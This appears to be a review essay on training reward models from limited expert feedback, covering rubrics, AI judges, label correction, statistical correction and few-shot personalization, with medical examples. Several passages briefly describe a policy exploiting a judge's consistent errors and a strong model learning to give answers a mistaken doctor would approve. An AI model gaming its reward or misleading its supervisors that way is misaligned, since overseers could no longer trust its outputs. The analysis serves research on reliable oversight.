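| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Explains why to correct only partly at first | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Shows the calculation, then lowers the dose | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Recognises how severe the condition is | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gives the full dose without warning of the risks | −1 | 0 | −1 |
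| **Total** | **22** | **22** | **9** |

Answer A meets every criterion, then adds that the patient needs no more blood tests until the next day. This is dangerous because doctors have to monitor potassium, which sodium bicarbonate can lower too far. The rubric doesn't mention potassium, so Answer A gets full marks and training doesn't penalize the bad advice.

Answer B recommends all 780 units and still gets 9 points. An answer that said only "this is an emergency, and an intensive care doctor should set the dose" would get at most 2 points, for recognising how severe the condition is. Training on this rubric would favour an overdose over a cautious referral. A rule that any unsafe dose scores zero would fix this, but such rules only cover dangers the expert has thought of.

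Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, also criticise adding up points, because answers that meet very different criteria can earn the same total. They instead weight each criterion by how well it separates good answers from bad ones, which improved results on difficult medical and scientific criteria by 2.8 to 5.6 points. Weighting can't help with a criterion that isn't in the rubric.

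Which criteria a rubric includes may matter more than how many points each is worth. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels, the score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%. When they kept only the essential criteria, it fell to 34.9%.

### Extracting a guide from comparisons

An expert who struggles to list her criteria can make some comparisons and have a model infer the criteria from them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) uses a language model to propose principles that might explain a set of comparisons. The method then groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and tests which ones help an AI judge reproduce the original choices.

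Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) needed only 70 comparisons to build a marking guide in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*. For each comparison, a model writes criteria that might explain the choice and checks whether a judge using them picks the preferred answer. If the judge doesn't, the model revises the criteria, up to ten times. The method then selects criteria that overlap as little as possible, stopping when new ones add little variety. This left about 60 criteria, which the method organised under five headings.

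With this rubric, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored 80.9% on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model can pick the better answer. A reward model of the same size, trained on 26 million comparisons, scored 78.2%. Xie and colleagues describe this as a 370,000-fold reduction in data.

That figure overstates what the 70 comparisons contributed. Across four benchmarks, the Qwen judge averaged 81.8% without a rubric, almost the same as the trained reward model's 82.0%. The rubric raised the judge's average to 84.6%, and Inverse Constitutional AI did nearly as well with 84.5%. Another trained reward model reached 90.9%. Most of the judge's ability came from its earlier training, and the comparisons added about three points.

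It is also unclear how much the rubric reflects the particular people who made the choices. Rubrics based on GPT-4's scores worked almost as well as those based on human comparisons (84.4% against 84.6%), which suggests both mainly describe qualities most judges value. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that rubrics from general conversations may miss what matters in specialised fields. If a criterion affects one comparison in a hundred, there is about a 50% chance that it won't affect any of the 70.

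### What each kind of feedback leaves unsaid

| Feedback | What the expert provides | What the model has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Which answer is better | Why, and whether either is good enough |
| Demonstration | One good answer | Which features matter, and what else would be acceptable |
| Edit | What to change in a draft | Why, and whether she likes the rest or merely tolerates it |
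| Comment | Reasons for judging one answer | Whether they apply elsewhere, and what she didn't notice |
| Rubric | Requirements and their importance | Anything missing from the list |

Gaps in a rubric are the easiest to repair, because an expert can read the list and add a line. The best way to find them is probably to look for faults in high-scoring answers. A doctor who saw Answer A would add a criterion about potassium, and the judge would then apply it to every later answer to that question. It makes sense to do this before training starts, because guides rewritten after the policy had changed barely helped in Ye and Benton's experiments.

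## How much of the expert's labelling can AI judges take over?

In some experiments on everyday conversation and summaries, AI judges did more than 90% of the labelling, and the resulting models did as well as those trained on human labels alone. Nobody has shown the same for specialists' labels. On questions about diet and mental health, an AI judge agreed with professionals only about two-thirds of the time, too seldom to replace many of their judgments.

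### From principles to comparisons

In 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which people write principles and a language model applies them. The model first criticises and rewrites its own answers to harmful requests, and learns to imitate the rewritten versions. It then produces pairs of answers, and an AI judge picks the answer in each pair that better follows one of the principles, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful answer. These choices are used to train a reward model, and the rest of the training works like ordinary RLHF.

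The AI judge replaced only the labels on harm, while people still compared answers for helpfulness. An instruction to choose the less harmful answer doesn't define harm, so the judge's labels depend on what it learned in training.

Researchers now call the general approach reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Judges today usually get more guidance, such as detailed criteria and solved examples, but they still have consistent biases. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) lists preferences for answers that are long, confident, in a particular position or written by the judge itself. Shuffling the answers corrects for the position bias but not for the preference for long answers, which doesn't depend on order.

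### Sending the hard cases to people

One way to divide the work is to have the AI judge label everything and people correct its mistakes, but this requires a way to find the mistakes without checking every label. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to find them.

1. *Label.* GPT-4o chooses the better answer in every pair.
2. *Look for suspicious labels.* A reward model learns from GPT-4o's choices, then scores the same pairs. If its scores strongly support a label, the label is probably right. If they contradict the label, GPT-4o probably made a mistake or the case is hard.
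3. *Correct.* The method reverses the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly and sends the next most suspicious ones to people.
4. *Retrain.* A new reward model learns from the human labels, each counted several times, and from the AI labels that look safest. The process then returns to step 2.

A reward model can find errors in its own training data because most of the labels are right and it learns the pattern they follow. This works for scattered mistakes, but if GPT-4o always favoured confident answers, the reward model would learn to score them higher too, and the wrong labels would look reliable. Xu and colleagues have people check a few of the labels that look most reliable, less than 0.1% of the data. This should catch a major misunderstanding but could easily miss a rare one.

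The method used human labels for 6% of about 161,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (roughly 9,700) and 7% of 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries (roughly 6,500). Accuracy on new pairs rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% on the conversations, and from 78.8% to 88.0% on the summaries. In a run of five rounds with no human labels, which started from a weaker AI judge, accuracy stayed at about 75%.

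Xu and colleagues then relabelled each dataset with the final reward model and used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on the new labels. The table shows how often another AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred the trained model to the same model before DPO.

| Labels used for training | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
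| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, after cleaning | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human labels, as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |

To "clean" the original human labels before the experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all of them and reversed the ones that conflicted with its predictions. This changed 25% of the conversation labels and 20% of the summary labels. RLTHF's human labels all came from this cleaned set, so no person labelled anything new.

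A reward model could therefore already predict the simulated annotator's choices. The cleaning removed much of the noise and disagreement that make real labels hard to learn from, so the experiment shows that RLTHF can reconstruct a consistent set of preferences with little annotation. Real doctors may often disagree on the cases that are hard for GPT-4o, and a single label wouldn't settle those cases.

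Other methods decide case by case how much effort to spend. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), built for e-commerce, uses a quick AI answer when that is reliable, slower AI reasoning when that is likely to help, and people for the remaining cases. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) describes an earlier method that escalates a case when the judge isn't confident, aiming for a set rate of agreement with people. Both methods depend on predicting when the AI will be wrong, and confident errors are harder to predict.

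### Extending labels that people have checked

Human labels can also serve as examples for the AI judges. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used them this way in *Skywork-Reward-V2* to build a dataset of 26 million comparisons.

Annotators first checked a "gold" set of comparisons. AI judges then labelled other pairs, with up to eight similar gold examples in the prompt. After each round, the team tested a reward model on the gold set and collected more pairs resembling those the model got wrong. After eight rounds, the team used two reward models, one trained only on gold labels, to decide which of the remaining tens of millions of public comparisons to keep. AI judges helped where the models disagreed with the original label.

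People checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, or under 2% of the final dataset. The number may be closer to 100,000, since the team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the dataset averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

Xie and colleagues measured their 370,000-fold reduction in data against these 26 million comparisons, most of which no person had checked for the project. The reduction is at most about 7,000-fold when measured against only the human-checked pairs.

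The small human share made a large difference. In an early version of the project, eight rounds of filtering by AI judges and a reward model, with no human guidance, raised the average benchmark score from 71.0% to 74.2%. With human guidance, it reached 79.0%. Reversing the labels judged wrong and adding those pairs back raised the score to 83.0%, but this barely helped without human guidance.

The reward model also improved more when annotators had more help. In a single-round test, it gained 0.4 points from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers, and 3.2 points from annotators who also had written guidance, search engines and AI assistants. The method's success depended on human labels made with AI help.

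Liu and colleagues report that AI judges with human examples matched the gold labels on 93% of objective questions, while people without AI tools matched them on 81%. This comparison favours the AI because the annotators had used AI tools to make the gold labels. The team also prioritised questions with objective answers and discarded pairs that annotators couldn't decide. For questions too specialised for the annotators, the team relied on AI judges because it wasn't paying for experts. The 2% figure therefore applies mainly to general questions and programming, and gives little idea of how many labels a medical version would need from doctors.

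### How often do AI judges agree with specialists?

The largest body of evidence comes from HealthBench. Physicians wrote its criteria and also marked whether AI answers met 34 common ones. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians and found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

Much of that agreement could be due to chance. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two people answering at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. HealthBench therefore uses a score called macro-F1, which gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, so that a judge can't do well by always choosing the more common answer. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, where 1 is perfect, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) got 0.707 on a sample of 3,000 cases. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, agreement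 ranged from 55% to 75% both between physicians and between the model and physicians.

AI judges did slightly worse in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation. Its two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items. On 52 cases shared with the original benchmark, AI judges scored about 0.67 against the original physicians on a similar measure, compared with 0.73 for those physicians against each other.

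Comparisons between two answers are closer to the labels used in RLHF. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare pairs of answers to questions in their own fields. An AI judge agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

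On business questions, an AI judge seemed to agree with experts more often than the experts agreed with each other. For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had 47 specialists write 413 questions about European business decisions and rank six AI models' answers to each. Their rank correlations imply that two experts put a pair of answers in the same order about 67% of the time, while the AI judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, matched an individual expert about 74% of the time.

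Arnal and colleagues warn against concluding that the judge is better than an expert. They attribute the judge's high correlation to its more extreme scores, but stretching the scores wouldn't change the order of the answers. A likelier reason is that the experts' rankings contain more random variation.

Suppose each expert orders a pair the way most experts would 79% of the time, and the experts make mistakes independently. Two experts then agree 67% of the time, because either both side with the majority or both go against it. A judge that always followed the majority would agree with each expert 79% of the time. A judge that went against the majority on one pair in ten would agree with each expert 73% of the time, which is close to what Arnal and colleagues observed.

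So an AI judge can agree with experts more than they agree with each other and still make errors that a panel of experts would catch. In training, those errors matter more than an expert's random slips, which tend to cancel out over many labels, because a policy can learn to exploit a consistent error.

The judge in EuroExec ranked the six models in the same order as the experts but overrated the best and underrated the worst. On a five-point scale, experts gave the best model 4.14 and the worst 3.04, a gap of 1.10. The judge gave them 4.54 and 2.72, a gap of 1.82. If AI judges do this during training experiments too, they will usually identify the better method but exaggerate how much better it is.

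Choosing the doctors more carefully probably wouldn't raise agreement much. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between doctors explained only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench's labels, while differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The rest depended on the particular case or was random. They also tried to predict which cases doctors would disagree on, using features such as the answer's length and the criterion's wording. Given one contested and one uncontested case, their best model would identify the contested one 58% of the time, so it would be little use for deciding when to ask a second doctor.

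Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Giving experts the patient's missing details may therefore help more than giving them a longer rubric, though missing context and ambiguous phrasing explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) sets a sensible standard for accepting a medical AI judge. It compares each of three senior physicians with the other two, with a fourth settling disagreements, and requires the AI judge to do about as well as the physicians. A team could add a check for consistent errors, since agreement alone doesn't rule them out.

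### Correcting a biased judge with a small expert sample

A few expert labels can correct an AI judge's average even when many of its individual choices are wrong. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced this method, called prediction-powered inference.

Suppose an AI judge prefers model A to model B on 70% of 10,000 items. On another 200 items, which experts also judge, it prefers A on 72% and the experts prefer A on 62%. The judge is ten points too generous to A, so the corrected figure is

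$$70\% - (72\% - 62\%) = 60\%.$$

The correction removes the judge's bias on average, however large that bias is. What it can't remove is the uncertainty from having only 200 expert labels. For yes-or-no judgments, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{d - g^2}{n} + \frac{p(1-p)}{N}},$$

where $d$ is the share of items on which the judge and the experts differ, $g$ is the gap between their averages, $p$ is the judge's average, $n$ is the number of expert-labelled items and $N$ is the number labelled by the judge alone.

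If the judge and the expert differ on 20% of items, the standard error is about 3.1 points. The 200 expert labels alone would give 3.4 points, so the 10,000 AI judgments add very little. If they differ on only 5% of items, always because the judge favours A, the gap is five points rather than ten and the corrected figure is 65%. The standard error then falls to about 1.6 points. Getting that precision from experts alone would take about 900 labels.

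A poor judge can even make the estimate worse. With the same ten-point gap but disagreement on 40% of items, the standard error would be 4.4 points. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by adjusting how much weight the judge's labels get, from none to the full weight used in the correction above.

With the best weight and a very large number of AI judgments, $n$ expert labels are as informative as $n/(1-\rho^2)$ expert labels would be without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge and the experts. The table applies this to 200 expert labels, assuming that the two models are evenly matched and the judge errs equally often in each direction.

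| Judge agrees with experts | ρ² | 200 expert labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 0.08 | 217 |
| 68% | 0.13 | 230 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 267 |
| 82% | 0.41 | 339 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 556 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 1,053 |

The first two rows use the rates that Szymanski and colleagues measured for psychologists and dietitians. At those rates, an unlimited supply of AI judgments would save a team only 17 to 30 expert labels. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2. An AI judge therefore saves many expert labels only where it already agrees with the experts, and a team needs expert labels to check whether it does.

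The correction is still needed when agreement is high. Arawjo found that statistical tests on raw judge scores can produce the most false positives when agreement is "almost perfect". This is probably because there is so little noise that even a slight bias looks like a real difference.

The correction also needs expert labels that were not used to develop the judge. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that if a model has trained on the same labels, its errors on them will look too small and the estimate will seem more precise than it is. A team that uses 200 labels to improve its judge needs a separate set for the correction. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for the size of that set and notes that people who treat predictions as real labels plan for too few.

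All of this helps more with measuring a model than with training one. The correction shows that the judge was ten points too generous on average, but not which of its 10,000 choices were wrong, so training on those choices would still teach the policy the judge's bias.

### When the "expert" is an AI model

Several of the largest savings in expert labels, including Google DeepMind's and those of Ye and Benton, come from experiments in which an AI model took the expert's place. Singh (2026) notes in *Scaling Up AI Alignment* that researchers still need to establish whether AI models can stand in for people's preferences and decisions.

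Some of the findings should carry over, because they concern how the policy and the reward model behave once they have labels. For example, if training on old answers leaves gaps in coverage, it will do so no matter who supplied the labels. Comparisons between methods are also more reliable than absolute numbers, since the methods being compared learned from the same simulated expert.

The number of labels needed is less likely to carry over to doctors. A judge that always makes the same choice can give one bit of information per comparison. If doctors agreed on comparisons as often as the two physicians in *JHealthBench-L* agreed on criteria, each choice would give about 0.41 bits, so a team would need about 2.4 times as many comparisons. Google DeepMind's simulator made noisy choices, but its noise followed the same Bradley-Terry formula that the reward model was based on, and doctors'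 noise may not.

Human disagreement could also change which method is best. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones. Part of this pattern follows from how they measured quality, but a weaker version remained after they corrected for that. A method that asks about uncertain pairs may therefore send doctors the questions they answer least consistently. The reward model's uncertainty isn't the same as the doctors', but where the two overlap, active selection would save fewer labels than it did in simulation.

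An AI expert may also be easier for a small model to imitate than a human one, because language models learn from much of the same text and may already apply many of the same standards. A psychologist's judgment may depend on years of seeing how patients respond, which the small model can't infer from a few comments. Nobody has measured how much this changes the number of labels needed.

In many of these experiments, the simulated expert also judged the final results. Real specialists could compare the trained model with the original instead. About 200 independent choices are enough to detect a 60/40 preference, which would take only about 33 hours at ten minutes each. This would show whether real experts also prefer the trained model, but not how many of their labels would have been needed to train it.

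### When the supervisor knows less than the model

In the experiments with simulated experts, the expert was usually a stronger model than the one being trained. A human expert, however, may understand the task less well than the model she is supervising.

AI doesn't seem to have reached that point on business decisions. On 33 of Arnal and colleagues' questions, evaluators who didn't know which answers were human preferred the expert's answer to those of all six models 74% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the experts, because each answered a question for which they had also written the checklist, and they had rewritten the questions until an AI model did badly on them.

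OpenAI studied the reverse case in 2023 by training strong models on labels from weaker ones, which it called weak-to-strong generalization. Its measure, performance gap recovered, is how far the strong model gets from the weak model's accuracy toward the accuracy it would reach with correct labels. If the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 75% with the weak model's labels and 90% with correct ones, it recovers half of the gap.

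When a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on standard language tasks, GPT-4 recovered roughly half of the gap. It recovered nearly 80% when training also encouraged it to favour its own confident answers over the supervisor's. But the strong models usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is the task closest to learning from an expert's comparisons.

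A strong model can outperform its supervisor when the supervisor's errors are scattered, because the correct rule is then easier to learn than the errors. RLTHF can find mistakes in its own labels for much the same reason. Geng and colleagues later trained a model successfully on the answers of two smaller ones, which is consistent with this explanation.

Consistent errors are more dangerous, and people may make more of them than GPT-2 does. OpenAI's researchers pointed out that future models may be very good at predicting human mistakes because they have read so much human writing. Such a model could learn to give the answer a doctor would mistakenly approve, even if it could have worked out the right one.

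## Can a model adapt to a new expert from a handful of answers?

A model can adapt to a new person from about four to ten answers if it has already learned how people's preferences vary. So far, researchers have shown this for tastes and styles, mostly with simulated users. None of the main experiments tested professionals on questions from their own field.

Suppose thousands of people have compared answers, and their choices differ mainly in how much they value detail and caution. A new doctor then only has to compare enough answers to show how much she values each. The model can take the rest of her reward function from what it learned about everyone else.

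### A mix of shared rewards

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, write each person's reward as a weighted sum of $k$ basic rewards that everyone shares:

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_{ij}\, R_j(x,y).$$

Here $R_j$ is a basic reward and $w_{ij}$ is its weight for person $i$. The weights can't be negative, and each person's weights add up to 1.

Suppose there are two basic rewards, one for detail and one for brevity. Answer A scores 3 for detail and 0 for brevity, and answer B scores 1 for detail and 2 for brevity. Someone who puts a weight of 0.8 on detail and 0.2 on brevity gives A a reward of 2.4 and B a reward of 1.2, so by the Bradley-Terry formula she picks A 77% of the time. Someone with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 gives A 0.9 and B 1.7, and picks B 69% of the time. Since each person's weights sum to 1, the weight on detail is enough to describe how these two people differ.

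In practice, training finds both the basic rewards and the weights from the choices of an initial group of people, so nobody has to name the rewards. For a new person, the method freezes the basic rewards and fits only the weights. Recommender systems use the same approach to predict which films a new customer will like.

Bose and colleagues' reward model describes each prompt and answer with 4,096 features, so a separate reward for each person would have 4,096 unknown weights. If each person's reward instead combines ten basic rewards, a new person adds only nine unknown weights, because the tenth follows from the others. By the worst-case formula $\sqrt{d^2/n}$, this would cut the labels needed about 200,000-fold, though real savings are far smaller. Someone also has to supply the comparisons used to learn the basic rewards.

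The most realistic test used PRISM, a dataset of feedback on chatbots from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Bose and colleagues learned the basic rewards from 643 of them and adapted these rewards to another 643, using about four comparisons from each. The adapted rewards predicted 71% of the new people's other choices, compared with 61% for a single reward model trained on the whole first group.

The benefit was less clear for paid annotators comparing summaries of Reddit posts. With 50 answers from each of 20 new annotators, LoRe reached 66.2% and the single reward model 60.0%. When the 20 original annotators each contributed 150 comparisons instead of 100, LoRe reached 66.7% and the single model 64.3%. The extra data closed over half of the gap, so part of an apparent benefit from personalization can come from training the single model on too little data.

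### Reweighting ready-made judges

Unlike LoRe, the earlier method HyRe doesn't need training data that records which person made each choice. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, attached 100 small output layers, or heads, to one reward model and trained them all on the same pooled comparisons. As in Google DeepMind's online method, fixed random networks keep the heads from all learning the same reward. Where the training data allows several interpretations, the heads can learn different ones. Together, the 100 heads add only 0.03% to the size of a model with two billion parameters.

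A new expert's choices then determine how much weight each head gets. Suppose two heads start with equal weight, and the expert makes three choices. Head A gave each of her choices a probability of 0.8, and head B gave each 0.4. The probability of all three choices is 0.8³ = 0.512 under A and 0.4³ = 0.064 under B. The odds are now 8 to 1 in favour of A, so A's weight rises from 50% to 89%.

This is Bayes' rule, but HyRe uses a variant that counts mistakes:

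$$w_k \propto \exp(-\text{number of choices that head } k \text{ predicts wrongly}).$$

Head A predicted all three choices correctly and head B predicted none, so the odds become $e^3$, or about 20 to 1, and A's weight is 95%. Counting mistakes limits the damage when the expert clicks the wrong answer by accident. Bayes' rule can almost eliminate a good head after one such click if the head gave that answer a very low probability. Under HyRe's rule, one wrong prediction divides a head's weight by 2.7, however low that probability was. On a test of whether reward models favour refusing harmful requests, ten examples raised accuracy from 59% to 71% with HyRe's rule, but only to 62% with a rule based on probabilities.

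The overall improvements were modest. On RewardBench, the original two-billion-parameter model scored 88.4%. Giving all 100 heads equal weight reduced this to 87.1%. HyRe scored 88.5% with five examples from each test set and 89.7% with ten. When Lee and colleagues used the reweighted heads to choose among several summaries, 16 examples raised the win rate against a random choice from 61.4% to 63.5%.

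HyRe also can't adapt a model as much as fine-tuning can. On Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, it raised accuracy from 51% to 58%, while fine-tuning on that data reached 73%. But fine-tuning cut accuracy on the helpfulness comparisons to 32%, while HyRe kept it at 64%.

### When none of the judges fits

Reweighting can only compare the heads with one another. Suppose neither head resembles the expert, and head A gave each of her three choices a probability of 0.4 while head B gave each 0.2. The odds are again 8 to 1, and Bayes' rule gives A a weight of 89%. Yet A predicted the other option each time. Flipping a coin would have given her three choices a combined probability of 0.125, about twice A's 0.064.

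Weighting the heads by their number of mistakes keeps them equal here, since both were wrong every time, but this method can fail in the same way over a longer series. If A predicts 8 of 20 choices correctly and B predicts 4, A's weight rises to 98%, even though A is less accurate than a coin flip. Additional answers make the method more certain but no more accurate.

Negating A's scores would easily predict an expert with the opposite preferences, but HyRe and LoRe can't do this because their weights can't be negative. A sensible precaution is to check whether the adapted reward predicts the expert's choices better than chance and better than the original reward model.

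Lee and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting can't recover a reward outside the range of the heads. On four datasets from outside preference learning, reweighting did no better than equal weights. They suggest this is because the data had changed in ways that none of the heads captured.

### Which choices identify a person

Other methods train a network to infer a person's preferences from her choices. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses an encoder that reads a few of her comparisons and produces a short list of numbers describing her, which the reward model uses to score answers. The encoder gives a range of plausible descriptions rather than one, and a wider range means more uncertainty about her preferences.

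*Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024) uses a related design called a neural process. It encodes each choice separately and averages the results, so it works with any number of choices, including none. In a simple simulation with two kinds of user, its accuracy was 75% with no choices, 88% with three and 97% with ten.

Both teams also simulated users who always choose the more helpful answer and users who always choose the more honest one. They kept only pairs on which the two kinds of user disagree, which limits a single reward model to about 50% accuracy. Poddar and colleagues reached about 75% with two to eight answers from each user. With four kinds of user whose choices partly overlapped, accuracy fell to 61%, compared with 53% for a single reward model.

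Predicting the choices of one real person among hundreds is clearly much harder than telling two simulated types apart. When Bose and colleagues ran Poddar and colleagues' method on PRISM, it correctly predicted 58% of new people's choices, about the same as the reward model they had started from (57%), and more examples barely helped. Bose and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, though, and may not have tuned it as carefully.

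Some choices reveal nothing about a person. If both kinds of user would pick the same answer, seeing someone pick it doesn't show which kind she is. Kobalczyk and colleagues calculate how often the best possible guess is wrong after one choice:

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi},$$

where ρ is the correlation between an answer's helpfulness and its honesty. If the two are unrelated, the error rate is 25%. If the correlation is 0.7, the two kinds of user disagree on only a quarter of pairs, and the error rate is 37%. The other three-quarters of the time, the guess is no better than a coin flip.

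At that correlation, there is a 24% chance that five randomly chosen pairs include none that separates the two kinds of user, and a 6% chance that ten include none. One well-chosen pair would be enough if people never made mistakes. This suggests that active learning should instead aim to ask about pairs that the known kinds of people would answer differently. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues halved the number of questions needed by choosing those that would reveal most about the user. They didn't test this with language models.

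### Practising on invented people

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) puts a person's earlier choices in the language model's prompt and trains the model to use them. The training covers many people so that the model learns to infer preferences from a few examples. Few datasets have enough choices from each person, so Singh and colleagues used AI models to generate over a million preferences for invented people, including 1,500 with different ages, genders and locations.

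Eight choices between two answers carry at most eight bits, enough to distinguish 256 kinds of people. For invented people the model hadn't seen before, GPT-4o picked the personalized answers over the original model's 66% of the time after the model saw one of the person's choices, 72% after four and 83% after eight. When the model first wrote a description of the person, the win rate rose to 90%, about the same as when the original model was given the person's true description.

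Singh and colleagues then recruited 50 real people, who preferred the personalized answers to the original model's 68% of the time. This is good evidence that training on invented people can help real ones, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from personalization. In the tests with invented people, a model trained on the same kind of preferences without any personal examples had already won 72% of comparisons with the original model, and the human study didn't include that version. A direct test would show each participant some answers written for someone else.

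The invented people were also unusually consistent, and doctors are unlikely to be as consistent in their choices. At first, the descriptions of these people contained so little detail that a simulated person's choice on a given pair was nearly random. Singh and colleagues added details until the choices became much more predictable, and regenerated data when the simulated people disagreed with each other too much. They also left out questions about values and focused on topics such as travel and films.

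### Without a crowd to learn from

A hospital may not have a large set of comparisons showing how specialists differ. *FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions and fits a separate reward for each person.

1. *Find features.* GPT-4o reads the questions and possible answers, without anyone's choices, and proposes 20 qualities on which the answers differ, such as humour.
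2. *Score the answers.* A small language model rates each answer from 1 to 5 on every quality.
3. *Fit the weights.* The person picks her favourite answer to each question, and the method finds the 20 weights that best explain her choices. Weights can be negative, so someone can dislike humour.
4. *Train.* A language model writes several answers to each question, the personal reward ranks them, and the model learns from the ranking.

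Thonet and colleagues built two datasets to test this. DnD has ten fantasy characters and 129 situations, with three possible actions in each situation. ELIP has eight user profiles and 100 questions, with four possible answers to each question. GPT-4o made all the choices for each character and profile. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted these choices on new questions. All methods used the same small model, Phi-4-Mini.

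| Method | DnD, 64 answers per character | ELIP, 50 answers per user |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33% | 25% |
| Earlier choices in the prompt, no training | 46% | 30% |
| Ordinary reward model | 64% | 72% |
| FaST | 69% | 75% |

The ordinary reward model matched at least 96% of the choices it had trained on, so it had largely memorised them. FaST had only 20 weights to fit, which made it less prone to memorising, and it stayed accurate on ELIP with just 16 answers. Putting choices in the prompt worked poorly, which suggests that Singh and colleagues' training was necessary, at least for small models.

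FaST's advantage was smaller when the models had to write answers. An AI judge preferred its best version to the unpersonalized model 78% of the time, compared with 75% for ordinary DPO trained on the same choices. On ELIP, DPO did slightly better.

ELIP's users are also very simple, differing only in whether they want expert or childlike explanations, long or short answers, and a friendly or impersonal tone. Three bits are enough to identify one of the eight possible combinations, while 50 choices among four answers can provide up to 100 bits. A real specialist's preferences would probably take far more than three bits to describe, and Thonet and colleagues acknowledge that the profiles may not capture the variety of real users.

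The results for Grog, an aggressive barbarian among the fantasy characters, are more encouraging. He often had no good option, because GPT-4o had written mostly sensible actions. An AI judge scored the actions chosen for him 2.87 out of 5 for how well they suited him, and the trained model's own actions 3.30. FaST had used his choices among poor options to learn what he would like better. An expert who dislikes every answer she is offered could benefit in the same way, if the 20 qualities include what she cares about.

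Other methods adapt without changing any weights. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (Chai, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) uses a few examples to adjust a reward model's internal activations, without putting the examples in the prompt.

*Sample Efficient Alignment Learning With Episodic Control* (Do, Tran and colleagues, 2025) introduces ALEC, which stores texts in memory with their estimated values. As the language model writes, ALEC looks up the stored texts most similar to each candidate, estimates the candidate's value from theirs, and selects the best candidate. It updates each stored value according to how certain that value is. ALEC outperformed earlier methods on harmlessness, helpfulness and summarisation with few requests for feedback, though the feedback came from a reward model instead of a person.

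A memory like this can store a judgment that no mix of shared rewards would represent. If a doctor gives a low rating to an answer that omits potassium, the rating can immediately lower the estimates for similar answers. The memory won't help with questions unlike any she has rated. It can also be misled by answers that look alike but deserve opposite ratings, such as "take these together" and "don't take these together".

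### From taste to professional judgment

When a model adapts to a person's taste, it succeeds if it predicts their choices, because those choices are the standard. An expert's choices are evidence about something else, such as whether a treatment is safe, and the expert may be right about it when nearly everyone in the training data is wrong.

A method that weights each kind of judge by how common it is will start with low odds on an expert with rare standards. Suppose 2% of the people in the training data share her standards, so the odds start at 49 to 1 against her. If each of her choices is twice as likely under her own standards as under the majority's, it takes six choices for her standards to become the more likely explanation. If only one question in four separates her from the majority, it takes about 24 answers. HyRe avoids this problem by starting with equal weights, but it still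 needs a head that matches her standards.

The model may not have such a head. If no one in the training data noticed when an answer left out potassium, nothing in training would have led the model to learn a basic reward for mentioning it. The doctor's answers could then show that she is more cautious than most people, and the model would add general warnings but still leave out the one she wanted. In this case, a comment or a line in a rubric would teach the model more than further comparisons.

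Learning the variation from other specialists would help, but doctors may not differ from one another in the way these methods assume. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between doctors explained very little of the variation in their HealthBench judgments. If that is typical, giving each doctor her own reward would gain little, and it would be better to pool their answers and learn how doctors as a group differ from the public. The methods in this section could still do that by adapting to the profession instead of to each doctor.

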